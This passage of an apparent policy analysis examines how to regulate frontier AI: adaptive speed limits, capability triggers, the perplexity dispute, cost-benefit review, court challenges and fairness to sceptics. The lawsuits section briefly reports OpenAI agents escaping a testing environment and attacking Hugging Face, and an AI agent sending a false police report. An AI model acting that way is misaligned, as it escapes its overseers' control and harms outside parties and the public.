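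A tax set in advance from the regulator's estimate can stop a harmful general release, but it can't get the size of the first trial right, because at any tax rate a more optimistic developer wants a bigger trial. With one setting of the model, the size of the trial grows with the square of the ratio between what the developer expects to gain from the information and what it expects the trial to cost. A developer who estimates that ratio to be twice as high tests on four times as many people. The regulator could adjust the tax for each developer's beliefs, but developers would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

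Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should set the size of the trial directly, then use the results to approve the product or withdraw it. Britain's financial regulator has let firms test new products on limited groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have copied it. Among the American AI bills, the MONITOR Act comes closest to this approach because it requires approval before release. The Massachusetts amendment requires the testing but not the decision to approve or withdraw the product.

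The model measures success by the regulator's estimate of the harm, so it doesn't help citizens who disagree about that estimate. It also assumes that the developer can withdraw a product after the trial and leave no harm behind. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but not for an AI model whose weights someone has stolen or published.

### Speed limits that move

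*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning and drops the assumption that a mistake can be undone. In the model, a company chooses at each date how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The company learns from scaling and from the passage of time, and always knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society, either because other people suffer much of the harm or because it keeps an outsized share of the gains.

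Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator that can use taxes, subsidies or bans but doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how much risk it wants to take. They look for the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and wants. Their answer is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given its own information, and lets the company go that far free of charge but no further.

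A simple version shows how the limit moves. Suppose that scaling the technology to level l brings a gain of l if it is safe and a loss of l² if it is dangerous. If q is the chance that it is safe, the expected gain is q × l − (1 − q) × l², which is largest at:

**l = q ÷ (2 × (1 − q))**

The limit is 2 when q is 80 percent. If new evidence raises q to 90 percent, the limit rises to 4.5. If it lowers q to 60 percent, the limit would fall to 0.75, but the regulator can only freeze the company at 2 if it has already reached that level. A careful regulator would therefore set the first limit somewhat below 2 to keep the lower levels available.

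The paper's first theorem proves that no other policy has a better guarantee. The company sometimes goes slower than the limit. Because it is at least as willing to take risks as society, it does this only when it knows something that would make society want to slow down too. On average, the result is therefore never worse than if the regulator had run the technology itself.

The second theorem assumes a finite number of possible levels. It shows that the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to replace partway through. If the regulator instead promised to keep a limit fixed for five years, it would want to break that promise if alarming news arrived in the third year, and the company would know this from the start.

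*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows why the limit should be a hard stop instead of a rising tax. If disasters are rare and extreme, a company that hasn't seen one becomes steadily more confident, and may stay just confident enough to continue at every step, long after a regulator with the same information would have stopped. A tax alone puts no bound on how badly this can turn out for society. The paper also finds that the limit should change only when the regulator's own beliefs change, not when a company grows more confident.

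These results strengthen the case for a movable limit, but they don't settle the argument over AI. The guarantee covers everything the regulator doesn't know about the company, but not disagreement about the danger, because the model assumes that both begin with the same probability that the technology is safe. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out the risk that a foreign rival overtakes a company that obeys the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo do allow for safety research that gradually makes a dangerous technology safe, which brings their limit close to Gan's risk ceiling.

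### Choosing a trigger

Drafters use triggers because a statute can't contain a regulator's beliefs. A trigger is a stated observation or forecast that tightens or loosens a legal duty. For instance, a law could require an audit once a year, then every 120 days once any model completes a specified simulated attack. The drafters have to name the measurement, who takes it, the threshold, the duty that changes and the date it changes.

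A trigger set at the dangerous level comes too late, because officials need time to respond. Suppose they take nine months to confirm a result and bring a new duty into force. If the length of hacking task that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February, it will grow almost fourfold in those nine months. The trigger therefore has to be at about a quarter of the dangerous length. The Institute's estimate three months earlier was a doubling time of eight months, which would have allowed a trigger at just under half the dangerous length.

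Some tests give no early warning. On the Institute's hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and its successors solved every completed run. A rule triggered by the first success would have taken effect with no warning from the previous generation of models, so drafters also need tests of intermediate difficulty.

Drafters can set a fixed waiting period instead of measuring capability. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in late November that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company also delayed the start of its next training run by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. An inspector could check a waiting period from dated records. But 14 days is much shorter than the nine months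 in the AI Futures Project's version, and a fixed period is the same length whether the new model is harmless or alarming.

### Triggers based on forecasts

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, which applies if the company either observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended share-offering document filed on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. If the policy had counted only observations, Anthropic could have said that it had not yet met the threshold.

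Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But it added that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. A rule triggered by observed evidence therefore still needs someone to interpret that evidence.

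A forecast gives officials more time than an observation but is wrong more often. Suppose a forecast of danger is right 60 percent of the time. If a reporting duty costs $50 million and prevents $200 million of harm when the forecast is right, acting on the forecast gains $70 million on average. If a cap costs $5 billion and prevents $8 billion of harm when the forecast is right, acting on it loses $200 million on average. It makes sense to let forecasts trigger cheap duties that the legislature can easily reverse, and to require observations for expensive ones, unless the harm would be irreversible by the time anyone observed it.

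A company also has too much control over a trigger based on its own expectations. Anthropic volunteered its forecast in a document where misleading investors is illegal, which is some reason to take it seriously. A less candid developer could avoid the trigger by claiming to have no expectations. A statute would do better to use an outside panel's forecast, made on fixed dates by a method set by law, and to require developers to give the panel the data behind their own plans.

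### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI and Anthropic have been arguing in public about what a trigger should measure. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text.

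Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve.

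The proposal resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, with the limit raised only if monitoring improves. Its trigger can loosen the rules as well as tighten them, which is rare in AI legislation.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

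| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Developers can also easily game the measure by changing the training setup or the test format. A cap on pretraining would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

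Other evidence supports Kaplan on the main point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A trigger based on loss would not have fired for most of that time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among published models with the same perplexity, capability has grown about 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of published models. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a perplexity cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into the other methods.

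The numbers are also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word, which lowers the perplexity of each piece. If the numbers were compared directly, Anthropic would appear closer to a common limit than OpenAI and might have to stop first. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make Kaplan's figures wrong.

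Perplexity could still serve as one trigger among several, and Pachocki proposed it alongside "other measurements". A METR employee, speaking personally, called it a much better guide than compute, since much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan would combine a capability index with tests of how well models can evade safety monitoring and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up its own development.

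A law with several measures has to state how many must indicate danger. Suppose there are three measures with independent errors, and each has a 10 percent chance of indicating danger when there is none and a 30 percent chance of missing danger when it exists.

| Duty tightens when | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure raises the alarm | 27% | 3% |
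| At least two do | 3% | 22% |
| All three do | 0.1% | 66% |

A rule that applies when any one of the three measures signals danger suits a light duty, and one that requires two might suit a cap. A clause that requires all three to agree would miss most real dangers, though it may look careful.

### Review dates, expiry and delegated powers

Triggers deal with changes that the drafters foresaw. For changes they didn't foresee, a law can set a review date, when an official has to report on whether the law works, or an expiry date, when it lapses unless the legislature renews it. A review changes nothing if the legislature ignores it. An expiry date pushes the legislature to decide, but the law lapses if the legislature is deadlocked.

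The default should therefore depend on which mistake is harder to correct. Keeping an unnecessary evaluation duty for two more years costs developers some money, but letting a necessary one lapse leaves officials unable to see what companies are doing just when they may need to. Evaluation duties should continue until the legislature repeals them. A national compute cap should expire on a fixed date unless officials show that the extra time is still making AI safer, because the losses it causes grow every month and rivals may catch up. Its drafters should also specify how companies may resume training, since an abrupt end could set off a race.

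Rules that can change in only one direction go wrong even when each step is sensible. Suppose a duty can be tightened but never loosened, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that a false alarm tightens it. After ten years, there is a 65 percent chance that a false alarm has made the law permanently stricter. Rules that can only lapse have the opposite fault. If each yearly renewal has an 80 percent chance of passing, only about a third of such laws survive five renewals. Every trigger that tightens a duty should have a matching condition for loosening it, even if loosening requires stronger evidence.

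One-way rules can easily get into a bill. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let officials raise its compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. Legislators presumably wanted to spare small companies as training runs grew. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that developers were finding other routes to capability. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is below the threshold in California's and Illinois's laws. An official who could only raise a threshold could not bring such models back within a law's scope.

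A better clause would let the official raise or lower the threshold within a stated range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations. The official would publish the reasons, give developers notice and leave the legislature time to object. The legislature should vote on larger changes, such as turning an evaluation duty into a cap, because they involve a judgment about what people are willing to give up.

Speed is the main argument for delegation. Negotiators in Massachusetts have had one bill since July, and a frontier model can become outdated in less time. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on medicines, finance and climate policy to argue that governments should set up and empower AI regulators early, then develop their functions as evidence arrives. If an agency already exists when a trigger is met, its staff can recognize it. But its officials may favour or punish particular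 companies, so the people who measure a trigger should be separate from those who decide what happens next.

### When the regulator depends on the developer's data

Most of these triggers require facts that only the developer has, such as perplexity, training compute and the share of research that AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. These measures would be useful triggers, but a company that defines them can change the definitions when the results are inconvenient. The errors in three measures from one company's records are also unlikely to be independent, so the combinations in the table would work less well than they appear to.

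Outside testing can't fully replace those records. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, for METR) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. When tests stop distinguishing between models, evaluators rely more on what the company shows them. METR based its assessment of Anthropic largely on evidence it could not publish, so a legislator deciding whether a trigger had been met would have had to take METR's word for it.

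A regulator can see evidence that a company has good reason to keep from the public. A statute can require developers to keep specified records in a standard form and to give officials and their evaluators the unredacted versions, and it can make falsifying those records an offence. Evaluators could train a small model under agreed conditions to check that a company measures perplexity the way the law requires.

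The law also has to state what happens when data are missing. If a duty applies only when there is proof of danger, a developer can avoid it by keeping poor records. If missing data also trigger the duty, the developer has a strong reason to produce the data, but a small company that left gaps in good faith would face duties meant for a dangerous one. A short grace period would let honest companies fill the gaps before the duties apply.

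## Defending the mandate to reviewers, courts and dissenters

The agency that writes the rule may first have to convince White House officials that it is worth its cost, using costs and benefits worked out by an approved method. A company that faces new duties because its records have gaps may well then take the agency to court, where judges look for reasons that fit the evidence and the statute. Even if the agency wins both arguments, some citizens will still think the danger is imaginary. They want to know why they should have to live by a forecast they reject, and the agency can't answer them with a better cost-benefit analysis.

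### Which mandates need a cost-benefit analysis

A legislature doesn't need an estimate of the harm a law would prevent, so Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act without one. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill would cost the government and, if the cost is above a certain size, what it would cost private companies, but it doesn't have to compare those costs with the benefits.

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires federal agencies to weigh costs against benefits when they write rules, and to do a full analysis of any rule that affects the economy by $100 million or more in a year. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump reversed the change in January 2025. Independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission used to be exempt from White House review, but Trump ended most of that exemption in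 February 2025.

Six resident evaluators at each of ten developers would cost about €25 million a year at the salaries discussed earlier, well below the $100 million threshold for a full analysis. But benefits also count towards the threshold, so an agency that says its evaluators will prevent billions of dollars of harm has to produce the full analysis.

In the European Union, the Commission prepares an impact assessment for any proposed law with significant effects, and a separate board checks its quality. The assessment can compare options in words where monetary estimates would be meaningless. Parliament and the member states can then rewrite the proposal, and they assess their own changes only when they think it appropriate. The Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act didn't cover the duties that matter most for frontier developers, because negotiators added the rules for general-purpose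 models later.

### The American guidance on uncertain harm

American agencies take their method from Circular A-4, which is issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It is easy to cite the wrong version because OMB revised the circular in November 2023 and later withdrew the revision. The revision lowered the discount rate to 2 percent, explained how to analyse who gains and who loses, and described when agencies could count effects abroad, according to Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. It covered proposed rules from March 2024. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 circular, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Two months later, OMB's director also rescinded the revised version of the companion guidance on federal spending programmes and restored the earlier one (Vought,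 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). That guidance would apply to the budget of a government testing office.

Much of the 2003 circular suits catastrophes, although it has no special method for them. Agencies should report ranges and expected values where they can, and a rule with effects of $1 billion or more a year needs a formal analysis of its uncertainties. If the science is too uncertain for probabilities, an agency may describe separate scenarios without stating how likely each one is. For benefits that it can't express in money, it should use the break-even calculation, which the circular calls threshold analysis, to find how large they would have to be to justify the cost. The circular also suggests that agencies consider whether to wait for better evidence, and that they count the cost of waiting.

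The 2003 version's discount rates give less weight to distant harms. Under the 2023 version, $1 of harm avoided in 2050 counted as 62 cents today. At the 2003 version's rates of 3 and 7 percent, it counts as 49 cents or 20 cents. The choice of rate matters much less for a catastrophe before 2030. Agencies following the 2003 version also concentrate on people in the United States and report effects abroad separately. That doesn't weaken the case for the $4 billion evaluation law, because the calculation for it included only American lives.

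A good result under Circular A-4 is no longer enough. OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) told agencies to pick ten existing rules to eliminate for each new one, and to offset the new rule's costs fully with savings from deregulation. From the 2026 fiscal year, OMB also caps the costs that new rules may add. If an agency imposed the $4 billion evaluation duty by rule, it would have to find $4 billion of savings elsewhere, even if the rule prevented $31 billion of harm. The order exempts rules on national security, so an agency has a strong reason to present AI evaluations as a security measure. That description is fair for tests of hacking and biological weapons, but it would be a stretch for an audit of whether a company follows its own published framework.

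### Where a weak analysis could sink a rule

A rule can survive a poor analysis. Agency staff often write the analysis after choosing the rule, and it seldom changes the rule much. The draft rule then goes to OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), where other departments can object and lobbyists can press their case. Agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules at this stage, and OIRA formally sends back fewer than 1 percent. OIRA staff usually negotiate changes with the agency instead.

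A vague analysis gives those reviewers few specifics to challenge. If an agency wrote three pages on why developers should have "adequate" safety practices, OIRA could hardly calculate that the rule was 20 percent too strict. If the agency instead published detailed costs for an evaluation every 120 days, OIRA could ask why it shouldn't be every 180 days. An agency that does a more careful analysis is therefore more likely to have its rule changed, though the changes may improve the rule.

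Politics can override all of this. A president who wants a rule will usually get it past OIRA with a weak analysis, while one who dislikes the rule can cite that weakness to block it. The current cost limits make blocking it easier.

Companies or states challenge nearly every major rule in court. Agencies lose about 30 percent of these cases, and by one count the first Trump administration lost about 90 percent. But judges rarely examine the substance of a cost-benefit analysis. Most challenges concern procedure or whether Congress gave the agency the power it used.

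That last question became riskier for agencies in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent" catastrophic risk. If the Commerce Department had to decide whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster over the next four years counts as imminent, a judge could now reject even a reasonable answer. Congress should therefore define the word or expressly let the department define it.

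An agency that imposed a compute cap under an old statute would have a harder time defending it in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for rules of vast economic and political significance, and a cap that cost 1 percent of GDP would surely be such a rule.

### The record a judge expects

*Loper Bright* did not change how courts treat an agency's predictions. A judge may overturn a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means the agency ignored important evidence or can't connect the evidence to its choice. In 1983 the Supreme Court applied this test to the repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, and rejected the repeal partly because officials hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. An agency that requires risk evaluations without first explaining why reporting is not enough would make the same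 kind of mistake.

The best precedent for an AI agency is probably *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed that permanent storage would release no nuclear waste into the environment, although nobody had yet built a permanent storage site. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption and told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise, at the frontiers of science. A federal office that has tested frontier models for years could rely on this case more easily than a consumer protection agency could.

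The prediction still has to describe a danger worth regulating. In 1980 the Court struck down a limit on benzene in workplaces because officials had not first found that the existing exposure posed a significant risk. According to the lead opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. The median LEAP forecast implies that each American has about a 3-in-10,000 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 2030, which is much closer to one in a thousand than to one in a billion. The benzene case depended on the wording of one statute, so it is only an analogy, but the same opinion also states that officials don't need anything like scientific certainty.

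An agency is more likely to lose in court because its analysis is inconsistent. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court threw out a rule on shareholder voting after finding that the regulator had framed the rule's costs and benefits inconsistently. An agency would risk the same result if it assumed rapid progress when estimating AI's danger but slow progress when estimating the cost of delay.

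A mandate is also vulnerable if it relies on secret evidence. Since a 1973 case about cement plants, courts have expected agencies to publish the technical data behind a rule so that critics can respond. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative about Anthropic. An agency that relied on that evidence would need to let the challengers' lawyers see it in confidence, or have enough public evidence to support the rule without it.

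Courts review statutes much more leniently than agency rules. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said a legislature's economic choices may rest on "rational speculation" without supporting evidence, so a forecast that would barely support an agency rule is more than enough for an act of Congress. The main exception is speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on how their services might harm children, because it made them give opinions on a contested subject. A law that compels a developer to publish its opinion of catastrophic risk could meet the same objection. Requiring incident reports is safer because they state facts. Reporting requirements are the lightest kind of mandate, but they can raise a speech problem that a compute cap might avoid.

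European judges review both laws and agency decisions using a test called proportionality. A measure has to be suitable for its aim, no more restrictive than it needs to be, and not out of proportion to what it achieves. For the second requirement, judges compare the mandate only with milder measures that would work as well. They allow EU lawmakers wide discretion on technical matters and usually intervene only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate.

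Courts do check the evidence and estimates behind a law. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although nobody had proved that it spread resistant bacteria to people. The court held that regulators could act before they had proof, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. Four years later, the Court of Justice struck down a cotton subsidy scheme because lawmakers had left some labour costs out of their estimates. An evaluation law backed by laboratory trials and cyber tests should therefore pass, while a court could more easily dismiss the risk as hypothetical if a cap were backed only by a median forecast of extinction.

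### Company leaders' warnings as grounds for a halt

Private groups have also asked a court to impose a limit directly. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems run research towards such models on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). No company had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

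The suit relies heavily on forecasts by the defendants' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei's estimate last year of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning, in its share-offering document, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

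These statements are awkward for the companies, and courts generally admit a defendant's own words as evidence, but the statements prove less than the plaintiffs need. Altman also predicted "great companies" in the meantime, and his remark sounds at least half like a joke. Amodei's 25 percent has no date and no definition of the bad outcome. The share-offering document describes the size of a possible loss but not its likelihood, and lawyers fill such documents with everything that might go wrong. Even a precise 25 percent would supply only the first term of the formula. The plaintiffs would still have to show how much of the risk an order binding only five companies would remove, and why that reduction is worth the loss to users.

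Forecasts of catastrophe alone would probably not have allowed the nonprofits to sue the AI companies. California's unfair competition law lets private parties sue only if they have already lost money or property, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused such a loss. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. They also describe harm that has already happened, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

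If they won, the judge would have to decide what "more capable" means. Two models can rank in opposite orders on pretraining loss and benchmark scores, as GPT-4.5 and o3 do, so the answer would depend on the measure. A judge could appoint experts, but a legislature can hold hearings, fund an agency and revise the measure next year.

California's attorney general has a stronger case with a narrower aim. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI over a July incident in which hundreds of the company's AI agents got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI learned of it from the victim days later. A court can examine what the company knew and did without predicting whether AI will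 cause a global catastrophe. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

Florida has asked for something close to a mandatory evaluation. In September it asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Other plaintiffs argue that leading AI companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Companies can therefore be sued for agreeing to slow down as well as for continuing. That is a decent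 argument for a statute, since Congress could require a slower pace and exempt companies that comply from antitrust claims.

The Public Citizen suit could discourage companies from giving warnings, whether or not it succeeds. If a warning can become grounds for an injunction, company lawyers will advise executives to stop giving them, and regulators will lose forecasts they need for triggers. American securities law already gives companies some protection from private suits over predictions they make in good faith. An AI law could similarly protect forecasts that developers file with a regulator, while still punishing developers for false data.

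### Binding people who reject the forecast

A mandate can survive a court challenge and still be unfair to people who think it pointless. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability estimate owes the public an explanation of it, and it can't give one if the forecaster has none. They think this matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on publishing AI models openly. A small firm that builds its products on open models would lose its business to prevent a disaster that it has reason to think will never happen.

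In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls held that citizens deciding basic constitutional matters should use reasons that others can accept, and should rely on science only where it is not controversial. He was mainly worried about one group imposing its religion or moral philosophy on another. Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is hardly a basic liberty, although publishing its weights might be, if weights count as speech.

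The principle would also forbid too much if it applied to every disputed prediction. Central banks put people out of work by raising interest rates on the basis of inflation forecasts that some good economists reject. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that those forecasters have a track record. But in early 2020 governments closed their borders against a virus too new for anyone to have a track record of forecasting it, and few people think they had to wait until every reasonable person agreed about the threat.

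A more direct reply is that doing nothing also imposes a policy based on a belief that some people reject. If the state lets a developer go ahead, everyone else has to live with whatever risk results, including those who think it is large. They didn't consent to this, and the view that the danger is negligible is as controversial as the view that it is serious.

This reply shows that people worried about AI also have a complaint, but not that their complaint should prevail. Everyone imposes small risks on strangers, for example by driving, and a state that banned every risk imposed without consent would have to ban nearly everything. The strength of the complaint therefore depends on the size of the risk. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, which gives the average American roughly a 5-in-10,000 chance of dying that way over four years. The LEAP median implies a risk of about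 3 in 10,000 by 2030. Governments respond to the road risk by requiring licences and inspections, not by banning cars. Someone who accepts the LEAP figure can reasonably expect similar treatment for AI, but someone who thinks the figure is a hundred times too high still has grounds to object.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people could forbid a dangerous activity if they compensated those the ban disadvantaged. On that view, the public should pay a small firm that loses its open model. It is much less obvious that the public should compensate a frontier developer for letting an auditor in.

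The best reply is to choose a mandate that people with very different forecasts can support. The five experts in an earlier example put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 10 percent. If a mandate removes a tenth of the risk, how many of them should support it depends on its cost.

| Cost of the mandate | Chance of disaster at which it breaks even | Experts who should support it |
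|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 4% | 1 of 5 |
| $40 million | 0.4% | 2 of 5 |
| $4 million | 0.04% | 5 of 5 |

Cutting the law's cost from $40 million to $4 million wins over three more experts without changing anyone's forecast. Defenders of the law might do better to work on reducing its cost than to spend months trying to persuade sceptics that the risk is 1 percent.

Supporters don't have to share a reason either. One may fear extinction, another may care about fraud, and a third may expect the tests to prove the alarmists wrong. Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", and legislatures often make them. But such an agreement covers only what people agreed to. The third supporter never accepted a compute cap, so a clause that automatically imposed one after bad test results would exploit that supporter's vote. This is another reason for the legislature to vote again before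 imposing a cap.

### Grounds that need no precise forecast

Some arguments for oversight don't start from the probability of harm. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Two years later Congress required American factories to tell their neighbours which dangerous chemicals they kept and released. Factories have to report even if no one has shown that their chemicals are hurting people, because the neighbours are entitled to know which chemicals are nearby.

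The same right to know supports reporting duties for AI. People exposed to a risk can't sensibly vote, insure themselves or complain if only the company knows about it. The right also supports checking that the reports are true, since false reports don't inform the public. It gives less support to risk evaluations, because sending outsiders to look for unknown dangers is a greater burden than disclosing what a company already knows. Imposing that burden requires some reason to think there is something to find, but a rough forecast is enough, perhaps only that the danger isn't negligible. The right to know also has limits, because publishing a full account of how a model helps with a weapon would itself be dangerous.

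Honest dealing is a separate justification for oversight. A company that advertises its safety practices, or uses them to raise money, can't reasonably object when someone checks whether it follows them. This argument supports compliance audits without any forecast of their benefits. It doesn't apply to a company that promises nothing, so a law would first have to require every large developer to publish a safety framework.

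Ordinary negligence law goes further, because it requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. But the best-known American test of reasonable care, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss, as a consequentialist would. A duty of care can justify risk evaluations, but anyone who defends them on that basis still has to estimate the danger.

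Others object less to the danger than to who decides about it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it badly. A few executives now decide how much risk everybody else runs. Pettit's argument supports a public power to approve or refuse new models, as in the MONITOR Act. It doesn't show that officials should refuse any particular model, and it counts equally against officials who could impose a cap unchecked.

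No ground of this kind justifies a compute cap. The nearest candidate is a right not to face any risk of extinction without consent, which would require only a forecast that the risk is above zero. But patients who would die waiting for a treatment the cap delays haven't consented to the cap either. To choose between these patients and the people a catastrophe would kill, a legislature has to estimate the likely number of each.

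### A checklist for an honest justification

A defender can put the essential steps of the argument on one page, so that reviewers, judges and dissenters can find the step they disagree with. The right-hand column applies these steps to the hypothetical $4 billion evaluation law.

| What to state | The evaluation law |
|---|---|
| The forecast | A 0.3 percent chance by 2030 that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. The law removes 3 percent of that risk. |
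| Its source | The chance is the median answer of the LEAP experts in mid-2026, who disagree widely. The 3 percent is an assumption that nobody has measured. |
| The break-even point | At a 0.3 percent chance, the law has to remove 0.4 percent of the risk. If it removes 3 percent, it is worth having at any chance above 0.04 percent. |
| The decision rule | Expected value, tested on chances from 0.003 to 3 percent. The law fails the test at the bottom of that range. |
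| Who pays | Developers, and their customers if prices rise, at about $12 per American over four years. Users pay more if releases have to wait. |
| What would change the verdict | Good evidence that the chance is below 0.04 percent, that companies would do nearly all of this anyway, or that delays push the cost above $31 billion. |
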